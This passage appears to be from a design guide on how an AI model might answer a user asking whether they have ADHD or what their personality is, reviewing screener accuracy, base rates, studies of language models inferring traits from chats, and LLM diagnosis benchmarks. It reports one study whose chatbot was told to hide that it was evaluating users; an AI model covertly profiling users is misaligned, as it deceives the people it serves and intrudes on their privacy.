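| also caused significant impairment | 32 | 40 |
| also first reached the required level in that period | 21 | 24 |
| also occurred outside periods of heavy substance use | 18 | 10 |
| also had no better explanation in another disorder | 13 | 3 |
| also appeared in more than one setting | 6 | 2 |

About 95% of those who had enough symptoms on the checklists did not end up with a late-onset diagnosis. The researchers excluded most of the adolescents because the symptoms did them little harm. Of the 24 people who first reached the required level in adulthood, they excluded 14 who had impairing symptoms only during heavy substance use. They excluded two adults at the next step only because they lacked their interviews. The two remaining adult-onset cases had complicated psychiatric histories, and the panel's clinicians found it hard to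 say where the symptoms came from.

An assistant would be wrong to tell Dana that 95% of people with a positive screener don't have ADHD, because the researchers excluded everyone who had ADHD in childhood. The figure covers only people who seem to develop it later. We can also learn little from it about women or about anyone whose trouble starts after the mid-twenties. The list of reasons is more useful for Dana, since an assistant could ask about substance use, which Dana hasn't mentioned.

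Two cases also weaken the most obvious argument against ADHD in Dana's account, which is the good school reports. Both involved men with very high IQs whose symptoms increased slowly from childhood and lasted into their twenties. Sibley and colleagues think the men's ability had probably hidden their ADHD, so it was identified late but hadn't started late. Good school reports therefore make childhood ADHD less likely but don't rule it out, especially if they consist mostly of grades.

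### How accurate the questionnaires are

Researchers measure a screening questionnaire's accuracy by its sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who test positive. Specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. Both depend on whom they tested, so a questionnaire doesn't have one fixed accuracy.

The Adult ADHD Self-Report Scale (ASRS), developed with the World Health Organization, has 18 questions about ADHD symptoms. The first six form a separate short screener, which is probably the one Dana took. According to *Prevalence of ADHD in Accident Victims*, the result is positive if at least four of the six answers reach a set frequency. For three questions "sometimes" is enough, and the other three require "often" or "very often".

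Published accuracy figures for the ASRS vary widely. *Increased risk of provisional premenstrual dysphoric disorder (PMDD)* cites a sensitivity of 68.7% and a specificity of 99.5% from population surveys. At those rates, the scale misses almost a third of people with ADHD but rarely flags anyone else. *Prevalence of ADHD in Accident Victims* cites 66.6% and 64.9% for a German version, and *Impaired health-related quality of life, and depressive symptoms* cites 92% and 69%. These studies used different versions of the scale, different scoring rules and different groups of people.

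The comparison group explains part of the spread. Brevik, Lundervold and colleagues (2020), in a validation study of the ASRS, compared 646 diagnosed patients with 908 people from the general population. Most people in the general population have few symptoms, so they are easy to tell apart from people with ADHD. It is harder to tell ADHD from another problem that also impairs concentration. *Psychometric properties of ADHD screening and diagnostic tools* tested patients with severe substance-use disorders and reported a substantial risk of false positives from the six-question ASRS. Of the instruments it compared, only the DIVA-5, a structured diagnostic interview, combined good sensitivity with good specificity.

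The change is larger for an autism questionnaire, the 80-item Ritvo Autism Asperger Diagnostic Scale-Revised (RAADS-R). Its developers tested it on 201 autistic and 578 non-autistic people. *Self-reported sex differences in high-functioning adults with autism* reports that the questionnaire missed six of the autistic participants and wrongly flagged none of the others, for a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 100%.

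In *The Effectiveness of RAADS-R as a Screening Tool for Adult ASD Populations*, Jones, Johnson and colleagues (2021) compared RAADS-R scores with the records of 50 adults whom health professionals had referred to an English autism clinic. Of these, 49 scored above the questionnaire's cut-off, but only 17 received a diagnosis. The questionnaire identified all 17 but correctly ruled out only one of the other 33, a specificity of 3%. The median score was slightly higher among people without a diagnosis (154) than among those with one (138). A positive result raised the chance that a patient at this clinic would be diagnosed only from 34% to 34.7%.

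Fifty patients is a small sample, and they filled in the RAADS-R at home, although its developers wanted a clinician present. But a user who finds the questionnaire online also fills it in alone. Jones and colleagues point out that anxiety and depression can resemble autism on such questionnaires, and both are much more common among people on a clinic's waiting list than in a healthy comparison group.

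The AQ has a similar record. Jones and colleagues note that it had high sensitivity and specificity in early research and that British guidelines recommend it for screening. But they also review a study of 93 adults at a specialist service, in which neither AQ nor RAADS-R scores differed between those who were diagnosed with autism and those who weren't.

ADHD itself can produce a positive result on an autism test. Eriksson, Andersen and Bejerot (2013), in *RAADS-14 Screen*, tested a 14-question version of the RAADS-R on 135 autistic adults and 508 psychiatric patients. The median score was 32 for the autistic adults and 15 for patients with ADHD. The recommended cut-off is 14, so more than half of the patients with ADHD would have screened positive for autism. If an assistant suggests one online test after another, the user will probably screen positive for several conditions because of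 the same few difficulties.

### What clinicians and informants miss

Clinicians overlook some people who have a condition, and the person's own account may then be the first sign of it. Jones and colleagues cite a report that 29% of autistic adults, and 46% of those with Asperger's disorder (a former diagnosis now included in autism), were not diagnosed until adulthood. Women are more likely than men to be diagnosed with ADHD late.

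Masking is one reason to give weight to what users say about themselves. A woman who rehearses small talk, copies other people's expressions and goes home exhausted may seem entirely at ease to her colleagues. In Vazire's terms, masking turns a visible trait into an inner one, which gives the person an advantage over every informant. A clinician who relies on an hour of observation may also miss the trait.

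Masking complicates the accuracy figures, because researchers usually treat the clinic's decision as correct. In the study by Jones and colleagues, a diagnosis required a positive result on a standard observation of behaviour, among other things. If an autistic patient's masking led to a negative result on that observation, the study would have counted a correct questionnaire result as a false positive. The clinic diagnosed 37% of the men and 29% of the women, although the women's median score on the RAADS-R was somewhat higher. These differences could easily be chance, since the study included only 14 women, four of whom received a diagnosis. Masking is unlikely to explain most of the 32 apparent false positives, because the patients were mainly men and other conditions can raise the score.

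Autism can also go unnoticed in psychiatric patients, because an existing diagnosis may seem to explain everything. *The 'lost generation' in adult psychiatry* studied patients whose autism nobody had recognised in childhood, and lowered the RAADS-R cut-off from the usual 65 to 50 to miss fewer people. A lower cut-off produces more false positives, which a clinic can accept if a full assessment follows. An assistant can't offer a full assessment, so it has more reason to leave open whether the user is autistic.

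If a user who suspects they are autistic says "nobody ever noticed because I hide it", an assistant shouldn't answer that someone would have noticed. It also shouldn't treat the lack of visible signs as support for autism, because most people without visible signs aren't autistic. It can ask what the hiding involves, how long it has gone on and what happens when the person stops. Specific answers about childhood are better evidence than the word "masking", which a user may have picked up from a video.

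### From a positive result to a probability

Dana's screener was positive. What Dana wants to know is how likely ADHD is, given that result. The answer is the positive predictive value, the share of people with a positive result who have the condition. It depends on sensitivity, specificity and the base rate, which is the share of the group that has the condition:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

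The first term in the denominator is the share of the whole group who are true positives, and the second is the share who are false positives.

Suppose 1,000 people take a screener with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. If the base rate is 3%, roughly the usual estimate for ADHD among adults, 30 people have the condition and 970 don't. The screener correctly flags 27 of the 30 and wrongly flags 97 of the 970. Of the 124 positive results, 27 (22%) are correct.

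If the base rate is instead 30%, the screener flags 270 of the 300 people with the condition and 70 of the 700 without it. Of the 340 positive results, 270 are correct, or 79%. The questions and the accuracy are the same as before, but someone who screens positive now probably has the condition, whereas before they probably didn't.

Odds make the calculation quicker. A positive result multiplies the odds of having the condition by the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, here 90% ÷ 10% = 9. Odds of 3 to 97 become 27 to 97, and odds of 30 to 70 become 270 to 70. For the RAADS-R at the clinic that Jones and colleagues studied, the multiplier was only about 1.03, so a positive result barely changed the odds.

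The published figures for the ASRS lead to very different probabilities:

| Sensitivity and specificity | Correct positives at a 3% base rate | Correct positives at a 30% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 90% (the example above) | 22% | 79% |
| 68.7% and 99.5% (ASRS in population surveys) | 81% | 98% |
| 92% and 69% (ASRS, cited in a Danish context) | 8% | 56% |
| 66.6% and 64.9% (ASRS, German version) | 6% | 45% |

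When a condition is rare, how far a positive result can be trusted depends mostly on specificity, because there are so many people without the condition to flag by mistake. The 99.5% specificity in the second row comes from general populations. Someone who sleeps badly and is anxious is more likely to get a false positive than the average person in such a survey. An assistant that applied the 81% to Dana would be far too confident.

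### The base rate among people who ask

The right base rate for Dana is the share of people with ADHD among those who ask an assistant whether they have it. Nobody seems to have measured it. It is probably above 3%, since people with attention problems have more reason to ask. It may well be below the rate at a specialist clinic, where a professional has usually decided that an assessment is worthwhile. Even then, most patients may not receive the diagnosis, as at the English autism clinic, where 34% did.

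In *Increased risk of provisional premenstrual dysphoric disorder (PMDD)*, 27.8% of those who considered themselves to have ADHD said that a clinician had diagnosed it. This isn't a base rate for users who ask an assistant whether they have ADHD. Some of the other respondents may have ADHD without a diagnosis, which would make the true share higher. But the survey also counts people who already have a diagnosis, and they have little reason to ask, so the share among users who do ask could be lower.

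A base rate of 10% is a reasonable middle case. At that rate, if 1,000 people took the 90% screener, 90 would get a true positive and 90 a false positive, so a positive result would be right half the time. The base rate and the screener's accuracy are both uncertain, so an assistant has no good grounds for giving Dana a percentage. It can say that a positive result is a reason to look further, and that many people who get one turn out not to have ADHD.

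Designers also need to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If Dana is asking because the screener came out positive, the assistant should compare Dana with other people who ask after a positive screener. That group's base rate already includes the result, so multiplying the odds by nine again would exaggerate the probability. If the assistant goes through the 18 symptoms in conversation and Dana says yes to most of them, those answers are not independent confirmation, because they come from the same person and cover much the same ground as the screener. A parent's memory or an old school report would add much more.

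### Sorting Dana's account

The *European consensus statement on diagnosis and treatment of adult ADHD* recommends that clinicians check the diagnostic criteria and also ask about medical and psychiatric history and about the family, since ADHD is highly heritable. Dana has said little about any of this.

Facts that count for ADHD:

- **The missed deadlines.** Two years is well over the required six months, and the deadlines suggest real impairment at work. They don't show impairment anywhere else.
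- **The positive screener.** It raises the probability, by an amount that depends on the uncertain figures above.

Dana's recognition of the ADHD videos adds little, because many people without ADHD would recognise themselves too.

Facts that count against it:

- **The start of the trouble.** It began with a remote job when Dana was about 29, and the loss of an office routine could explain it. A routine could also have been holding long-standing ADHD in check.
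- **The good school reports.** They make symptoms before the age of 12 less likely, but ability or a well-organised parent may have hidden them.
- **The short nights.** Five to six hours of sleep can harm anyone's concentration. Dana can say whether the short nights began before the missed deadlines.
- **The anxiety.** It can also harm concentration, but it is recent and the missed deadlines go back two years. It may be a result of the trouble at work, so it counts less than the sleep.

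Questions that only school records or an informant could settle:

- **Were there several symptoms before the age of 12?** Teachers' written comments, such as "bright but rarely finishes", would be more useful than grades. A parent might remember how much help homework took.
- **Did the problems exist before the remote job?** A former colleague or manager could say whether Dana met deadlines easily or only with constant reminders.
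- **Do the symptoms appear outside work?** Dana can describe unpaid bills and half-finished chores, but a partner or flatmate can better judge how they compare with other people's.

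## Estimating personality from conversations

Dana's assistant could try to estimate Dana's traits from six months of stored chats, without asking any questions. Researchers test this by giving a language model something people wrote or said and comparing its scores with the same people's scores on a personality questionnaire. They usually report the match as a correlation. Published results range from just below 0 to above .7, depending largely on what the text was about and how the model scored it.

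### Four ways to get from text to a score

The quickest method is to ask a model for the scores directly. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) gave GPT-4 the transcript of a chat and asked it to rate the user from 1 to 5 on each of the Big Five. They did this three times and averaged the answers. The test was zero-shot, meaning that GPT-4 saw no examples of correctly scored chats and could rely only on associations from its general training, such as how outgoing people tend to write. *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits* describes a similar method in which the model also rated its confidence in each score. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* reports that this confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, so an assistant shouldn't offer its own certainty as evidence.

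A model can instead fill in a questionnaire on the person's behalf. The ten-item Big Five Inventory (BFI-10) has two statements for each trait, and those for conscientiousness are "does a thorough job" and "tends to be lazy". If the model gives Dana 4 out of 5 on the first and 3 on the second, the second is scored in reverse as 6 − 3 = 3. Dana's conscientiousness score is the average of 4 and 3, or 3.5. *Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) found that GPT-4o did better this way than by rating the traits directly. Users can also check the model's answers, and Dana can dispute "tends to be lazy" more easily than a 3.5.

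Developers can also fine-tune an existing model for the task. They train it on texts from people whose questionnaire scores they have until its output matches those scores, then test it on texts from other people. Some fine-tuned models produce a number, and others are classifiers that sort people into groups. Older classifiers sorted people into "high" and "low" with accuracies of around 88%, but such figures are hard to interpret because most people are near the middle of a trait, where the line between high and low is arbitrary. PsyPost's *AI's personality-reading powers aren't always what they seem, study finds* adds that one popular dataset is full of personality jargon. A classifier can score well on such texts by spotting the jargon.

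A guided interview changes the text being scored and can be combined with any of these scoring methods. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, the chatbot asked 20 questions, four for each trait, such as "Tell me about a recent mistake you made. How did you handle it?" A second model then read all 20 conversations and scored the traits. The designers asked about specific events because questions like "Are you organized?" would have turned the interview back into a questionnaire.

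An assistant that answers Dana from memory is rating directly, even if it never writes down a number.

### The same model in three kinds of chat

*Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023) reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could rate people's personalities from their Facebook updates with an average correlation of .29. Peters and colleagues tested whether a conversation would reveal more. They had 566 people in the United States exchange 15 messages with a GPT-4 chatbot and then fill in the BFI-2, a 60-item Big Five questionnaire. The average correlation between inferred and questionnaire scores was .44 when the chatbot was told to gather evidence about the user's traits, .22 when it was told to get to know the user, and .12 when it was told only to be "a helpful assistant".

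Half of the participants had instructions to chat as they would with someone they had just met. The other half could use the chatbot however they liked, which is closer to Dana's situation. These are the correlations for the second half:

| Trait | Chatbot gathering evidence | Chatbot getting acquainted | Plain assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .48 | .32 | .02 |
| Conscientiousness | .38 | .07 | .06 |
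| Extraversion | .50 | .11 | .09 |
| Agreeableness | .25 | .18 | .18 |
| Neuroticism | .64 | .27 | .19 |

Each figure comes from fewer than a hundred people and could easily be off by .2, so small differences between traits mean little. The difference between the first and last columns is much larger, even though GPT-4 scored both. GPT-4 could rate personality moderately well when someone had drawn out the relevant information, but hardly at all otherwise.

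Peters and colleagues call their results a lower bound because the chats were short and the prompts simple. They also suspect that people who use a chatbot because they need something reveal more than people in an experiment.

### Real ChatGPT histories

In *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 ChatGPT chats from 668 people, about 93 each, and fine-tuned a small language model, RoBERTa, to sort people into three groups on each personality trait. Desmarais, in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports that the participants, ChatGPT users in the United States and Britain, also took a standard personality test. The model was right up to 61% of the time. It did best on agreeableness and emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism), did poorly on conscientiousness,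 and improved with longer histories.

An accuracy of 61% is less impressive when compared with chance. Random guessing among three equal groups would be right 33% of the time. If the groups are unequal, always guessing the largest would do better. For example, if half of the participants were in the middle group, always answering "middle" would be right 50% of the time. The 61% is also the best of many results. Cögendez and colleagues found accuracy above chance only "in multiple cases", so accuracy did not exceed chance for some combinations of trait and topic.

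Their abstract highlights extraversion, for which accuracy rose by 44% in chats about relationships and personal reflection. This increase is relative, so a baseline of 33% would become 48%, which still puts about half of the people in the wrong group. Few ChatGPT messages are about relationships or personal reflection, and Dana's chats are mostly about work.

Dana's assistant is also not a classifier trained on hundreds of people's scores. *ChatGPT 4 and personality prediction*, a small study by Eslami, Cheetham and Valizadeh, comes closer to what it would do. After 36 people had used ChatGPT for 12 weeks, the researchers asked GPT-4 to act as a psychologist and rate their personalities from what they had typed. The correlation was .40 for neuroticism and between .03 and .20 for the other four traits. With so few people, a correlation below about .33 can't be told apart from zero. Twelve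 weeks of ordinary use therefore gave no clear advantage over 15 messages, except perhaps for neuroticism.

### Interviews, diaries and newer models

The guided interview in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* did considerably better. Its 33 participants talked to Gemini 2.5 Flash and then filled in a 50-item Big Five questionnaire. Correlations between the two methods ran from .38 for agreeableness to .58 for extraversion. With 33 people, the true value behind the .38 could be anywhere from about .04 to .64. The paper calls the two methods "statistically equivalent" for three traits because their average scores didn't differ significantly, but a small sample often fails to show a real difference.

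Another interview study had much weaker results. *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used interviews with 518 American adults, including firefighters, patients with multiple sclerosis, students and people recruited after an injury or trauma. A human interviewer had asked them about the previous day and about stressful or emotional events. Four models, including GPT-5 Mini, rated the transcripts, and the researchers compared these ratings with participants' BFI-10 scores. The correlation was below .30 for every trait. Repeated runs of GPT-4.1 Mini gave nearly the same scores, so a user who asks again and gets the same description can't conclude that it is accurate.

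Fine-tuning helped a great deal with the same interviews. In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026), correlations between GPT-5 mini's ratings and the questionnaire ranged from −.09 to .16, and instructions to reason step by step hardly changed these correlations. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini reached .72 for conscientiousness and .63 for agreeableness, but stayed slightly below zero for openness. For extraversion, two identical training runs gave .39 and .17. The mix of participants may explain part of the success. A model could learn to recognise a firefighter's vocabulary and predict the firefighters' average score, which would improve the correlation without distinguishing one firefighter from another.

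Yet models without such training have also done well. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026), seven commercial models rated people's personalities from their spontaneous streams of thought or daily video diaries. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind*, the study covered more than 160 people, and the models answered questionnaire items as each person would. Their scores agreed with self-ratings about as well as friends' and relatives' ratings usually do, or better, though that comparison relied on earlier research because the study didn't collect ratings from friends or relatives. The average across models agreed best, presumably because the models' separate errors partly cancelled out.

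The Kent State team behind the firefighter interviews suggests that free narratives may reveal more than answers to set questions about stress. Their ten-item questionnaire is also less reliable than a longer one, which lowers every correlation. Wright and colleagues used several models and, in the diary sample, several days of speech per person. Newer models can therefore estimate personality from some texts but not from others. Current models are stronger than any in these studies and may do better, but only when the text contains information about personality.

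In *Stories of Your Life as Others* (Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic, 2026), models wrote fictional life stories based on real people's personality profiles, and other models recovered the traits from the stories with a correlation of about .74. Because these stories were written to express a profile, they contain far more information about personality than a request to fix a spreadsheet does.

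### Scores that are too high, too low or too similar

A correlation shows whether a model ranks people correctly, but not whether its scores are too high or too low. If a model added a point to everyone's agreeableness score, the correlation wouldn't change, but many people would get an overly flattering description.

Early research on ChatGPT and short texts found such a positivity bias on all five traits. Later results are more mixed. In the study by Peters and colleagues, GPT-4 underestimated every trait, by about 0.4 points for openness and 1.6 for neuroticism on the five-point scale. Underestimating neuroticism is flattering, but underestimating the other four traits is not. Eslami and colleagues found that GPT-4 overestimated low scores and underestimated high ones.

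The newer models in the 2025 interview study placed too many people in the middle and high groups, especially for agreeableness and conscientiousness. In the worst cases, they rated nearly 300 more people "high" than the questionnaire did. The participants had described themselves as slightly below the middle of the scale on both traits, so a model that rates most people as fairly kind and reliable by default would make this error. The direction of the error depends on the model, the trait and the people, so designers need to check each assistant separately instead of subtracting a fixed amount to correct for positivity.

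### What a correlation of .44 means for one person

Standardised scores make the uncertainty easier to see. On this scale 0 is the average, and 1 is one standard deviation above it, higher than about 84% of people. If both measures are roughly normally distributed, two formulas give the best estimate of someone's questionnaire score and its typical error:

best estimate = r × text-based score

typical error = √(1 − r²)

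If a chatbot rates someone's extraversion one standard deviation above average and r is .44, the best estimate is 0.44 standard deviations above average, higher than about 67% of people. The typical error is √(1 − 0.44²), or about 0.90. The estimate is therefore 0.44/0.90 = 0.49 errors above average, which gives a 69% chance that the person is above average at all, compared with 50% without any text. The 95% range runs from −1.3 to 2.2, so the person could be less extraverted than about 90% of people or more extraverted than almost everyone.

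The same calculation for other correlations, always with a text-based score of 1:

| Correlation | Best estimate | Typical error | Chance of being above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| .12 (plain assistant) | 0.12 | 0.99 | 55% |
| .22 (getting acquainted) | 0.22 | 0.98 | 59% |
| .44 (gathering evidence) | 0.44 | 0.90 | 69% |
| .72 (best fine-tuned result) | 0.72 | 0.69 | 85% |

A portrait usually contains several claims. If it describes someone as above average on five traits, and each claim independently has a 69% chance of being right, all five will be right about one time in six.

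Cögendez and colleagues sorted people into three groups. If the groups are equal in size, a correlation of .44 puts about 47% of people in the right one. That is close to the 48% that their extraversion result would imply with a baseline of 33%. An accuracy of 61% would need a correlation above .7. No other test on ordinary chats has found a correlation near that, so the groups used to get 61% were probably unequal.

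### Why a questionnaire is an imperfect test

All of these studies use the person's own questionnaire answers as the correct result. But people misjudge some of their traits, and friends judge a few traits more accurately. If a model read someone's messages and correctly rated them as less creative than they rated themselves, its score would fall.

Agreement between a person's writing and their questionnaire answers can also be misleading. If Dana often writes "sorry, I'm hopeless at planning" and then ticks "disorganised" on a questionnaire, the two will match because both reflect Dana's self-image, which may be too harsh. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues therefore describe their scores as predictions of self-report, not direct measurements of personality.

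Short questionnaires add random error. The BFI-10's two openness items were only weakly related in that sample (a reliability of .43, where 1 is perfect). Even a flawless measure of openness would therefore be expected to correlate only about .65 with their total. For conscientiousness, the limit was about .83. Some of the low correlations in the interview studies thus reflect an unreliable questionnaire as well as poor ratings.

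Predicting what people do is a stricter test of the scores. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) cites a typical correlation of about .30 between people's self-reported traits and matching behaviour. If a text-based score predicted behaviour only through its agreement with the questionnaire, a correlation of .44 with the questionnaire would imply a correlation of about .13 with behaviour (.44 × .30). But the text may carry additional information. Wright and colleagues found that the models' scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health, which is better evidence than agreement with the questionnaire alone. The user's approval is weak evidence because people readily accept inaccurate portraits. In the guided-interview study, participants rated both sets of results about 4 out of 5 for accuracy, even though the two often disagreed.

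Researchers judge all these methods by how well they predict questionnaire scores, so the simplest way to get someone's score is to give them the questionnaire. A 60-item questionnaire takes about ten minutes. Conversation is more useful for finding examples of the behavior behind a score, such as how someone handled their last mistake.

### What work chats leave out

People ask an assistant for help when they have a task or a problem, so a chat history shows more of their difficulties than of the rest of their lives. Someone who can't start a report may write ten messages about it but never mention the one they finished easily last week. A model that counts problems will tend to underestimate how capable users are.

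Some traits also show up less in writing. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), language models talked to simulated users, and judges scored from 1 to 5 how well the replies suited each user's personality. Telling the models about the trait raised the score by 2.72 points for extraverted users, but by at most 0.35 for introverted, emotionally stable or closed ones. The evidence is indirect, since the users were simulated and the judges scored replies rather than estimates of personality, but it suggests that models respond mainly to obvious energy and emotion, and may treat a quiet user as having no particular personality.

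However, a conversation doesn't have to be about personality to be informative about it. Li (2026), in *The Effect of Prompt Construct Relevance*, scored the personality of 133 people from chatbot conversations about their vocational interests. The scores were about as valid as those from questions written to reveal personality. Still, talking about work one would enjoy involves likes, dislikes and reasons, which a request for a spreadsheet formula usually doesn't include.

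More text of the same kind may add little. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) gave a model the first 100 words, the first 1,000 words or all of each interview, which averaged nearly 3,000 words. Correlations were close to zero with 100 words, reached at most .22 with 1,000, and rose no further with the full interviews. The improvement that Cögendez and colleagues saw with longer histories may have come from a wider range of topics as well as from more words.

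A stored chat also contains text the user didn't write. Dana may have pasted in a manager's email or a colleague's draft, and the assistant wrote many of the polished paragraphs. If a model treats these as samples of Dana's style, it will partly describe the manager or the assistant.

### Moods and traits

Traits are lasting, while a state is how someone feels or acts at a particular time. An anxious message shows the writer's state when they wrote it. To estimate how anxious they generally are, a model needs messages from many occasions, preferably under different circumstances.

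Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, measured both differences between people and each person's changes from day to day. Each day for two to three weeks, 108 people recorded themselves talking for about a minute about the day's most significant event, and six models scored the recordings for tendencies such as negative emotion and impulsiveness. The scores' average correlation with people's own daily reports was .42 for differences between people over the whole period and .28 for one person's changes from day to day. Averaging over days gave a more accurate estimate than any single day, though two weeks is still a short time in a person's life.

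Everyone in that study spoke about the day's main event, good or bad. An assistant doesn't get such an even sample, because people choose when to use it. The diaries also missed some behaviour. The participants' own ratings of antagonism reflected more immoral and impulsive conduct than the models' ratings did, which suggests that people admit to such conduct when asked but don't volunteer it. An assistant that finds no sign of a trait in past chats shouldn't conclude that the user lacks it.

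### Consent to a portrait from old chats

Someone who pasted in a tense email in March wanted help with it. Using the email in November as evidence of their character serves a different purpose, and they might have written it differently, or not at all, if they had expected that use.

Users may not notice when a chatbot is assessing them. Peters and colleagues told their evidence-gathering chatbot to "under no circumstances let them know you are evaluating them", and participants found its conversations about as natural and pleasant as those of the chatbot that was only getting to know them. Stored summaries can also be easy to miss. Schneier on Security's *What LLMs Know About Their Users* (2025) describes a summary ChatGPT built from past conversations, with headings such as "Helpful User Insights". Users could see it only if they knew what to ask for.

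Cögendez and colleagues present their results as a privacy risk. According to Desmarais, they consider the risk to any one person fairly small but worry about large-scale manipulation, since even a weak estimate can help someone send political messages to millions of people. An estimate that is useful across millions will still often be wrong about a single user, who may take it seriously.

A user who asks "Going by everything I've told you, what am I like?" has agreed to let the assistant use old chats. Dana only asked, "What is my personality?", so the assistant should check before using them. One could argue that anyone who asks this of an assistant with a memory expects it to use that memory, and that constant requests for permission are tiresome. But a personality portrait is more intrusive than a recipe suggestion, and asking takes one sentence: "I can go by what you tell me now, or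 also look through our past chats, which are mostly about work. Which would you prefer?"

Permission to read a user's chats doesn't cover everything the assistant might then do with them. Peters and colleagues recommend disclosing the inferences an AI makes from a conversation. An assistant that describes a user's personality should therefore say which chats it used, so the user can point out that an email was a joke or that a colleague wrote it. The assistant should also ask before saving the description. If Dana uses an employer's account, other people may be able to read what it saves. Dana's colleagues haven't agreed to any of this, so a request to describe Dana doesn't justify describing them.

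### What Dana's six months of messages could support

The assistant could use the messages to describe how Dana uses it at work. If the dates show that Dana usually asks for help on the day something is due, the assistant can say so and give two or three examples. It can also describe recurring patterns, such as long detours into interesting side questions or requests to break a project into steps. Dana can check these statements against the messages and memory.

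They offer little basis for scores. In the setting most like Dana's, where users could do as they liked with a plain assistant, the correlation for conscientiousness was .06. With that correlation, a text-based score one standard deviation below average would mean a 52% chance that Dana is below average. Conscientiousness is the trait that matters most for the question about ADHD, because low conscientiousness and ADHD can look alike. Cögendez and colleagues' trained classifier also performed poorly on it. The high correlation for conscientiousness in the firefighter study came from a model trained on interviews, and Dana's assistant has not conducted one.

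The messages also all date from after Dana's trouble began, so they can't show whether Dana has always been disorganised or became so in this job, or whether Dana is an anxious person or is having an anxious few months. A few questions about other times and places would help much more than a longer history from the same job. For example, the assistant could ask how Dana planned a holiday before the remote job, or what a former flatmate would say about how Dana handled shared bills.

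The assistant could therefore write, "In our work chats you often follow up side questions, and you tend to ask for help close to a deadline. I mostly see you when you're stuck on something, so I don't know what you're like the rest of the time." If Dana wants to know their Big Five scores, the assistant can offer a questionnaire and then discuss the results.

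## How well language models recognise disorders

A questionnaire can give Dana a set of Big Five scores in ten minutes, but finding out whether Dana has ADHD takes a longer clinical assessment with several steps. Most research on language models has tested only whether they can name the disorder in a written description of a patient. Dana's message is harder to work from because it leaves out much of what a clinician would want to know and may not describe a disorder at all.

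### What a clinician does

NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, recommends that only specialist psychiatrists, paediatricians and other professionals trained in ADHD diagnose it. The clinician discusses the person's symptoms in different parts of their life, takes a full developmental and psychiatric history, assesses their mental state, and gathers reports from people who have observed them. The clinician also considers physical health and other conditions. For a diagnosis, the symptoms must cause at least moderate impairment. Rating scales can help, but NICE advises against diagnosing ADHD from them alone.

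MHCAG's *Assessment of ADHD in Adults*, guidance for clinicians in Oregon, says an assessment takes at least two or three visits. That gives the clinician time to collect history from several sources, see whether the symptoms persist and consider other diagnoses.

ACAMH's *ADHD Learning Guide* (2025) lists anxiety, trauma, sleep problems, autism and learning difficulties as conditions in which ADHD-like symptoms may appear. One person can have several of these, so finding anxiety doesn't end the assessment. The clinician tries to work out which problem came first and whether the poor concentration continues when the other problem eases. To look for medical causes, they may ask about medicines and snoring, or order a blood test for thyroid disease.

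An autism assessment has similar steps but depends more on watching the person. Many clinics use the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule (ADOS-2), in which a trained examiner leads the person through set conversations and tasks, and scores what they do. One module is for adolescents and adults who speak fluently.

A text chat can do part of most steps:

| Step | What a chat can do | What it can't do |
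|---|---|---|
| Developmental history | Ask when the trouble began and what school was like | Check the user's memory against anyone else's |
| Informants | Suggest whom to ask, and read a school report the user pastes in | Question a parent separately from the user |
| Impairment | Ask for examples from work and home | See the user in either place |
| Observation | Take note of how the user writes | See restlessness, eye contact or gesture |
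| Other mental conditions | Ask about worry, low mood, trauma and substance use | Carry out a full mental-state assessment |
| Sleep and medical causes | Ask about sleep, illnesses and medicines | Examine the user or order a test |
| Diagnosis | Set out which facts fit the criteria and which don't | Make the qualified judgement |

Users can fill some of the gaps by asking a parent to write down what they remember. The assistant still can't tell whether a user has shared only some of the evidence, such as the two school reports out of ten that mention daydreaming.

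### Patients in textbooks

In *Integrating expert knowledge into large language models improves performance for psychiatric reasoning*, Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026) used vignettes (short written accounts of patients) from *DSM-5-TR Clinical Cases*, a teaching book that also gives the correct diagnoses. *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the researchers used 93 vignettes and the OpenAI models GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

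GPT-4o did best among the models asked directly for diagnoses. It found 76.7% of the correct ones, but only 40.4% of the diagnoses it named were right. The researchers then adapted decision trees from a professional handbook. They asked the model a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a symptom had lasted long enough, and the answers led towards or away from a disorder. With the trees, 65.3% of the diagnoses it named were right, but it found only 70.9% of the correct ones. The researchers had to revise the trees beforehand because the models misread terms such as "ego-dystonic" (at odds with how people see themselves) and confused substance use with the side effects of medicine.

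Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in a second study, *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models*, using 106 vignettes and a simpler aid. They showed the model its own diagnoses two at a time and asked whether the patient needed both or whether one better explained the other.

| Model and added step | Sensitivity, asked directly | Share of named diagnoses that were right | Sensitivity with the added step | Share right with the added step |
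|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, decision trees | 77% | 40% | 71% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, comparing pairs | 77% | 53% | 75% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1, comparing pairs | 75% | 57% | 73% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, comparing pairs | 79% | 63% | 77% | 67% |
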